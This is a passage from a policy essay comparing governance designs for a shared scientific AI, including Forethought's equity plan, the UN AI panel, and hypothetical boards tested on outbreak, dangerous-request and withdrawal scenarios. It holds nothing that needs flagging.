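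| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders, all high-income | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whether a country is in good standing, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders. The founders would have 67 per cent between them, just enough to pass a major decision without any LMIC votes. Companies' equity would carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the remainder, and the only check on it would be the need for five other founders to agree.

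Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 20 million people would get just under 0.04 per cent, about half the average low-income country's share of the votes at the IBRD. Even India would get only about 0.9 per cent. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so no LMIC would have one unless it bought more equity. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so a non-member would apparently receive profits and access but no votes.

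Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress. It concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks this arrangement may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything. LMICs could reasonably answer that a single country could still make the ordinary decisions.

### The UN's scientific panel

Developing countries have many more places on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the panel has no machines to allocate. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

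More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 40 members appointed in February 2026 include 17 citizens of low- and middle-income countries, counting China and Türkiye, which are close to the high-income line. Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda each have one member. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who proposed the Scientist AI design with colleagues, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

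Counting members by nationality overstates how many work in poorer countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists at least six of the 17 as holding posts at universities in Europe or North America, though two of those six also founded organisations in their home countries. An expert at Princeton may know Senegal well, but she does not have to make an answer work with the equipment in a Senegalese hospital. Developers of advanced AI are also represented on the panel, with an employee each from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

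The panel produces an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI outside military use. It sets no rules and cannot prescribe policy. Like the Global Fund's Technical Review Panel, it only gives advice, but no board decides on grants after reading that advice.

### When the host overrules the board

The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, but the vote did not give any developing country access to an American model. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", she said, singling out those that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

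The main objection to an allocation board for a scientific AI is that the board would not control the supply. The Global Fund's board shares out money that it has received or expects soon, and an unhappy donor can give less next time. An AI board would share out a service that somebody else supplies from day to day. If the US government repeated its June order, the board could not get any more questions answered, even if LMICs held every seat.

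A contract would stop the AI's developer from dropping poor countries for a richer customer. The board could buy computing time in advance at a fixed price, with compensation if the developer failed to deliver. This would do little against the host government, because a developer cannot lawfully supply what an export order forbids. Anthropic's paying customers also lost access in June. Compensation is useful only if a ministry can buy similar answers elsewhere.

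A treaty could bind the government too. It might exempt the board's share from export controls, except in emergencies that a set number of members recognised. Getting the host to sign would be difficult. The present US administration rejects the idea, and Congress has held up even the IMF's quota increase for almost three years. Governments can also leave treaties, though a notice period of a year or two would give the other members time to find another supplier.

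Spreading the machines over several countries would give the board more physical control. Forethought would put half of its project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that shut the data centres down. Such a switch could stop the host from taking the system for itself, but using it would shut everybody else out without restoring access for a health ministry that had lost it.

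The second part of the plan is more useful. A model cannot run without its weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Forethought proposes encrypting these, if technically feasible, and dividing them among the nine founders so that any six could unlock them. The United States could not then run the model alone, and the other eight could run it without American participation on the computing power they host. This would protect American allies. For the same protection, LMICs would need hosts of their own, which requires chips, electricity and money, and rich countries already restrict some exports of advanced chips.

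A smaller reserve may be more realistic. Ho and colleagues also draw on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, which keeps reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. For a scientific AI, the equivalent would be machines outside the main host country, running a version of the model that the board already holds. The host could refuse to supply the next version but could not easily remove the current one. Unlike fuel, computing time cannot be stored, so the board would have to keep the machines running and could lend out any time that LMICs did not need. The reserve model would also fall behind the newest one, perhaps within months.

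Countries could instead use models whose weights the developer has published. Nobody can withdraw such a model, because developers lose control of it once the weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But the board would lose control too, so it could not refuse a dangerous question. Each user would also need computers to run the model, a point Sadki (2026) makes to health ministries in the title *You cannot download a data centre*.

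A board that doesn't control the machines could still make overruling it more awkward by publishing its allocation. A host that blocked a malaria project would then have to do so openly and might have to explain why. The host also has commercial reasons for restraint. Stratfor warns that American limits on releases and exports could hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors, and competition with the Soviet Union helped persuade the United States to share its satellites. LMICs will have most influence while they can choose between suppliers with similar systems. They would have much less if one country's scientific AI were far ahead, which is also when access would be worth most.

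## Board designs for a scientific AI, tested on four decisions

If a government or company agreed to share a scientific AI through a board, it and the other members would still have to settle who gets seats and how many votes a decision needs. No such board exists, so the four designs below are hypothetical. Most of their individual rules come from existing boards, but the seat numbers, thresholds, time estimates and judgements are original analysis.

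In each design, the board controls a fixed pool of computing time on one system, and staff check every request for danger before the system answers it. "Providers" are the governments, companies and foundations that supply the money, the model or the computers.

### Four designs

- Design A is a weighted board, on which votes roughly follow contributions of money and computing. Of 100 votes, the largest provider has 40, the cap that Intelsat put on the American share in 1973. Other providers have 40, middle-income countries 15 and low-income countries 5.
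- Design B is a two-thirds board. Ten members represent providers and ten represent LMICs, with four of the LMIC seats going to low-income countries. A motion needs seven votes in each group.
- Design C is a panel board. It has the same 20 members, but a motion needs only six votes in each group. If it fails, the board votes again after 14 days, and 12 votes are then enough, provided that at least four come from each group. Outside experts rank requests for computing time, and their ranking takes effect unless five members of one group object within eight working days.
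- Design D is an independent board of nine people who take no instructions. Provider constituencies elect four of them, LMIC constituencies elect four, and those eight choose a chair.

| Design | Ordinary decision | Change to the formula or seats |
|---|---|---|
| A. Weighted board | 51 votes pass, 50 block | 75 votes pass, 26 block |
| B. Two-thirds board | 7 of each group pass, 4 of either block | Same |
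| C. Panel board, first vote | 6 of each group pass, 5 of either block | Same |
| C. Panel board, second vote | 12 pass, with 4 from each group; 7 of one group or any 9 block | Same |
| D. Independent board | 5 members pass, 5 block | 7 members pass, 3 block |

### A routine round of requests

Suppose that scientists submit 300 requests for long computing jobs and the machines have room for 100.

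Members of the weighted board would hardly need to vote, because each contributor could use its own share of the machines. The European Union applied this principle in its 2021 rules for EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, though it has since amended them. The Union pays for up to half of each of the largest machines and gets computing time in proportion, while the countries that host them get the rest. A round could be over in days. Low-income countries would have the best reason to reject the result, since they contribute little and would get little time, but they could not block it because all LMICs together have only 20 votes.

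The two-thirds board would probably vote on the whole list at once, after six to eight weeks of preparation, as for a Global Fund board meeting. Four members of either group could hold up all 100 jobs to get one more added. They would seldom need to, because staff would usually adjust the list beforehand, but that bargaining would favour requests with a determined sponsor over better requests that lack one.

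The panel board would finish in about a month, including the time for objections. Even if members forced a vote, the list would need only six votes in each group. When each member has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a motion, 72 per cent of motions pass under that rule, compared with 42 per cent under the two-thirds board's. Scientists in poorer countries would be the most likely to feel cheated, because they may have good questions but less practice in writing applications. A partial remedy might be to follow EuroHPC, whose board monitors how much of the Union's computing time each country's users receive and can propose extra help for those who lack skills.

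A board of nine independent members could approve a list in a week or two. Governments would have no direct part in the decision, but few ministers are likely to care much about a single round.

An expert ranking seems good enough here, because a scientist who is wrongly turned down only has to wait a few months for the next round. If the board does nothing, the ranking should take effect and the successful applicants should get access.

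### An outbreak and a two-day deadline

Next, a low-income country confirms an outbreak of an unfamiliar fever on a Friday evening. Its health ministry wants to know by Sunday evening which existing drugs are most likely to work. The job takes 2,400 machine-hours, or 24 hours on 100 machines, so the board has at most a day to decide.

The job could run under the weighted board. The largest provider would need 11 more votes to approve it, or could run it on its own share of the machines. But the ministry would depend on that provider's goodwill and might not get an answer if the two governments were in dispute.

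The two-thirds board could not hold a proper vote in time, since each LMIC member has a dozen or more governments to consult. The Global Fund avoids this delay by letting its chair and vice-chair take urgent decisions together. They must tell the board immediately, explain the urgency and report in full at the next meeting. The panel board would also be too slow, because it allows eight days for objections. The independent board could hold a call on Saturday morning and approve the job with five votes.

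A simpler design would have no voting. The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision has managed emergency vaccine supplies since 1997. Its members are WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and Médecins Sans Frontières. According to WHO, the secretariat circulates a country's request within a day, and the four agencies decide by consensus within two working days of having the information they need. They apply known criteria, such as laboratory confirmation of the disease, and draw on reserved stocks, including five million doses of cholera vaccine. By October 2022 they had sent almost 73 million cholera doses to 23 countries.

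Neither donors nor the governments of affected countries are members of that group, yet countries keep applying to it. They may have little choice during an epidemic, so their applications are only modest evidence that they accept the arrangement. Even this group would miss the deadline in the example, because two working days from Friday evening end on Tuesday.

For a scientific AI, a duty officer could apply similar criteria within hours. EuroHPC's director already has to grant direct access when the European Union requests it for a health emergency. The officer would check that the outbreak is real, that the question is about it and that the safety staff have no objection. If nobody acts by a deadline of, say, 12 hours, the job should start automatically.

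A ministry might call a routine job an emergency to jump the queue. The board could review each case afterwards and deduct the time used from that country's next allocation if the claim was false. Users whose jobs the officer interrupted would have some reason to complain, but a delay of days is less serious than the deaths the fever might cause.

### A refusal that LMICs oppose

A public laboratory in a middle-income country asks which changes might let an animal virus spread between people, so it can design a vaccine in advance. Safety staff refuse because the answer could also help someone make a weapon. Every LMIC member wants the laboratory to have the answer, and every provider supports the refusal.

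The outcome can depend on which side has to win a vote.

| Design | If inaction means refusal | If inaction means access |
|---|---|---|
| A. Weighted board | Refused: LMICs have 20 votes and need 51 | Refused: providers have 80 votes |
| B. Two-thirds board | Refused: release needs 7 providers | Released: refusal needs 7 LMIC members |
| C. Panel board | Refused, unless 4 providers change sides | Released, unless 4 LMIC members change sides |
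| D. Independent board | The chair decides if the others divide by group | The chair decides if the others divide by group |

On the two-thirds board, each group can block the other, so the default determines the outcome. Inaction should mean refusal, because the board can release an answer later if refusing was a mistake, but it cannot take back an answer that someone has already read.

The Global Fund's no-objection rule, under which a refusal stands unless four members of each group object, would suit dangerous requests better than it suits grants. A weapon could harm people in any country, so it is sensible to require support from both groups before releasing a dangerous answer. The panel board's second vote is less suitable, because ten LMIC members and four providers could release the answer after two weeks, even if the experts had not changed their minds.

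A refusal default gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as dangerous. Providers might call a request a security risk when the real threat was to a company's sales. LMICs would have good reason to reject refusals if the safety staff all came from provider countries and gave no explanation.

The independent board is strongest here because its nine members can read a confidential file, question the staff and decide within days. Twenty representatives could hardly consult more than a hundred governments about a secret. However, the chair's vote could be decisive, so LMICs would need a real say in who holds the position. Requiring six of the eight elected members to agree on the chair would give each side a veto.

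If an outbreak request also looks dangerous, the board should keep refusal as the default but shorten the review to a few hours. Staff might also split the question into parts, because a ministry that needs to know which drug to use may not need an explanation of how the virus became more infectious.

### A new formula or new seats

Now suppose that LMICs have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the computing time and want 30.

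On the weighted board, the change would need 75 votes. LMICs and all the smaller providers together have only 60, so the largest provider could block it alone. LMICs would have reason to reject that result, as low-income countries do at the World Bank. On the two-thirds board, four providers could block the change, but four LMIC members could also block a cut.

The panel board's falling threshold is a poor fit. Ten LMIC members and four providers could raise the share on the second vote, even if the six providers who objected owned most of the machines. Ten providers and four LMIC members could likewise cut it. Either side could lose a basic right in two weeks and would then have good reason to leave.

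On the independent board, the four members elected by LMICs would need three more votes, and the vote might take a month. But a finance minister who has to pay for more machines, or a health minister who has to accept less access, may not feel bound by nine people who took no instructions from any government. Governments would probably insist on ratifying the decision, which could take years.

Governments are slow to agree on rules for sharing. They are negotiating an annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement on how countries share dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and medicines in return. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year in May. African countries and the European Union then proposed competing models, and the July session ended without agreement on either. In November, member states again promised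 to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

If members cannot agree on a new formula, the existing shares should continue so that users keep their access. But if the shares continue indefinitely, the members who benefit from them have no reason to negotiate. Intelsat's temporary agreement had this weakness. Its terms lasted more than eight years, and Forethought notes that the American negotiators wanted them to last as long as possible.

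A limited automatic change would put some pressure on both sides. Suppose an outside review calculates that LMICs' share should be 32 per cent instead of 20. If the groups fail to agree within a year, the share could move a quarter of the way, to 23 per cent. LMICs would reject any offer below 23, and providers would resist anything above it, so the automatic figure would strongly influence the negotiations. The change should therefore be small enough for providers to accept when they join, but large enough to give them a reason not to stall.

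### Why one threshold cannot suit all four

Raising the required majority makes decisions harder to reach but protects more members from being outvoted. *Lit review of some international organisations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes earlier research that describes this trade-off. How much protection members need depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether they can reverse it.

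If every decision needed approval from two thirds of each group, an outbreak request would fail for lack of time. If every decision needed only six votes in each group, six middle-income members could agree with providers to cut low-income countries' access. No threshold can handle the dangerous request well unless members have also chosen what happens when a vote fails. If the default were access, the same four votes that protect LMICs against a bad formula could force the release of an answer.

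EuroHPC uses different voting rules for different decisions. On some tasks, the European Union has half the votes and the participating countries share the rest equally. On certain decisions about a particular supercomputer, each country's votes depend on its contribution to that machine, and a motion needs 75 per cent of all votes. Population also affects voting on other decisions.

| Decision | Harm from a wrong yes | Harm from a wrong no or delay | If the board does nothing |
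|---|---|---|---|
| Routine round | Some wasted computing time | A wait until the next round | Access, following the expert ranking |
| Outbreak | Interrupted jobs | Avoidable deaths | Access to reserved machines |
| Dangerous request | Possible mass harm, with no way to undo it | Delayed research | Refusal, with a right of appeal |
| Formula or seats | Members lose access or leave | Shares fall out of date | Access on the old terms for a year, then a small automatic change |

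### The largest provider threatens to leave

Suppose the largest provider supplies 60 per cent of the computing and threatens to leave unless the board stops serving a country the provider dislikes.

If the pool has 100 units of computing, LMICs' guaranteed 20 per cent gives them 20 units. After the provider left, the pool would have 40 units and LMICs would get 8, a loss of 60 per cent. They would need half of the remaining pool to keep 20 units. At the same time, their share of the votes on the weighted board would rise from 20 to 33 per cent, which would let them block changes to the formula.

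The provider has less reason to leave the weighted board, where it can block a change to the formula or seats by itself and needs only ten more votes to block anything else. On the two-thirds and panel boards, it has one vote in 20, so other members can resist it more easily. On the two-thirds board, four LMIC members can also refuse any concession that requires a vote. Their veto might strengthen the board's bargaining position, because the provider would know that the staff could not simply give way. But it only helps if the provider would rather stay than leave. Independents could not promise anything on behalf of governments, so the provider would probably negotiate with those governments directly.

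A smaller provider could also win concessions, as the United States did at Gavi by withholding its money. When it released the money in July 2026, it also required that none of it reach WHO through Gavi, in addition to the commitment on vaccines, according to Astro Awani's *AS tegas tidak akan salur dana kepada WHO menerusi Gavi* (2026). The release covers only the American fiscal years 2025 and 2026 (Gavi, 2026), so the United States can use the same pressure again.

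*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes discouraging arbitrary withdrawal through regular assessments of how countries take part in international AI governance, with consequences for their reputations. This might influence a middle-sized provider that cares about its reputation, but it seems unlikely to stop a powerful government that has already decided to publicly withhold money.

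Rules on leaving would help more. EuroHPC's members must give six months' notice and remain responsible for obligations they have already approved or incurred. A provider of a scientific AI could agree to finish approved jobs and give a year's notice, so the board has time to look for other machines. The provider's host government could still forbid it to honor that agreement.

### When LMICs unite or divide

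LMICs will not necessarily vote together, though providers might assume they will. The Group of 77 has 134 members, including both high- and low-income countries, and Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) says they share few interests. *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljic and Anspach, 2025) found that the group has stayed united in UN votes despite growing differences in income, but that vote counts overstate this unity.

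A united bloc of developing countries does not always serve its poorest members. According to *The Group of 77 in the International Climate Negotiations* (2023), large developing countries kept to the group's traditional positions in climate talks, while the least developed countries and small islands would probably have gained more from firmer commitments.

LMICs agree more easily on what they want from others than on how to divide it. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that they jointly demanded binding contracts with drug companies at the pandemic talks in September 2026. On a board for a scientific AI, they would probably agree on the size of their total share but disagree on how to divide it between countries such as Brazil and Niger.

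On the weighted board, LMICs have only 20 votes, but they can decide the outcome if they vote together. When the largest provider and the other providers disagree on an ordinary decision, each side has 40 votes, so the side that LMICs join wins. If middle-income and low-income countries back different sides, the middle-income countries' 15 votes decide the outcome, and the low-income countries' 5 votes make no difference.

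On the two-thirds board, a united LMIC group can block anything. If the six middle-income members disagree with the four low-income members, neither side can reach seven votes, so nothing passes. This protects the poorest countries, but it could also stall a formula that most LMICs want. To give low-income countries a veto, the board must reserve at least as many seats for them as the number of votes needed to block a proposal, so three seats would not be enough.

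On the panel board, providers could exploit a split between middle-income and low-income members by offering a deal to whichever side asked for less. The six middle-income members can pass a motion within their group against the votes of the four low-income members. If the six refuse to pass it, ten providers can wait for the second vote and win it with the support of the other four. The independent board is less exposed to this tactic because its members vote as individuals, but large emerging economies might dominate the elections unless some seats were reserved for candidates chosen by low-income countries.

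It would help to decide the size of the LMICs' share separately from how it is divided. Providers and LMICs would together decide the total, and LMICs would agree on a formula for dividing it. Providers would then gain less by favouring one group of LMICs, because a deal with that group could not increase what providers kept for themselves.

### The best case for each design

The weighted board is the most likely to attract a provider that could otherwise keep the system to itself. Forethought argues that an international project can get most of its benefits by giving other countries influence over only a few important decisions while the United States runs it day to day. That would make the project more feasible and less prone to delay. Forethought also notes that Intelsat made most of its early decisions unanimously despite the American majority. A low-income country that gets reliable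 access from a weighted board may be better off than one with a veto over a pool of machines that no provider has joined. But this depends on the largest provider staying interested in serving poorer countries, and in Intelsat's case rich countries lost that interest.

Any decision by the two-thirds board has the support of at least seven of the ten LMIC members and at least seven provider members. This gives LMICs a reason to accept decisions they dislike and lets providers defend the results at home. This support is most valuable for the formula, the seats and other rules that will bind members for years. Slow decisions on these rules do little harm, provided that the old rules still give everyone some access.

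The panel board is the only one of the four designs that combines regular access decisions with a direct way for governments to intervene. Experts do most of the work, and members can concentrate on the few cases that trouble them. It suits a system with many requests and few serious disputes. Its low thresholds would do less damage if members did not apply those thresholds to the formula, the seats or dangerous requests.

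The independent board can act quickly and keep secrets. Its members also have less reason than representatives to trade votes, because they have no ministry's project to defend. LMIC constituencies would directly elect four of the nine members, which gives them more influence than they have over the unaffiliated members of Gavi's board. But an expert elected by 60 governments cannot expect any one of them to agree to close a research programme.

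### What voting rules cannot provide

LMIC members who each represent a dozen or more countries would need their own staff. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends that developing countries create dedicated funds so that their governments, researchers and civil society can take part. These funds would make the members' advisers more independent of providers, but the poorest governments may not be able to pay for them. The board could cover a fixed number of analysts from its core budget, under a commitment that lasts as long as the providers' own, so that no provider could cut the analysts' pay after losing a vote.

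The board also needs to reserve machines for emergencies. If the pool has 1,000 machines, 100 would be enough to finish the fever job within a day. Between emergencies, scientists could use them for less urgent work, as long as staff could interrupt it. The board would need a rule for two outbreaks at once, such as taking more machines from routine jobs before making either ministry wait.

When the board departs from an expert ranking, it should publish its reasons. EuroHPC's board may depart from the ranking of research grant proposals only in justified cases. Fully explaining the refusal of a dangerous request could reveal part of the answer. The board could instead tell the requester the general category of risk and publish how many requests it had refused from each group of countries. A pattern of refusals would then be visible even if the individual files had to stay secret.

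An appeal should go to people who did not make the original decision. The Green Climate Fund lets developing countries ask for reconsideration when its board rejects a project. In January 2026 Oman did so for an early-warning project that the board had considered three months earlier. The fund's *Reconsideration request* register lists only one other case, Argentina's from 2018. Two requests in eight years could mean that the board rejected few projects or that countries saw little point in appealing. On a board for a scientific AI, 30 days would be a reasonable limit for deciding most appeals. If the reviewers missed that deadline, a dangerous answer should stay secret, but they should have to explain the delay to the board.

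Members should also fix the date for reviewing seats before the board starts work. The World Bank's five-year reviews show that a date is not enough without some consequence for failing to agree. After a second consecutive review ended without enough support for new shares, the Development Committee reported that directors would consider how to prepare better for 2030. The directors had already discussed 17 simulations, so a lack of preparation is unlikely to have been the problem. For a scientific AI, five years is too long to wait for the first review, because the providers, the machines and the countries able to use them may all have changed by then. Three years would give members some experience of the first formula before they had to revise it.
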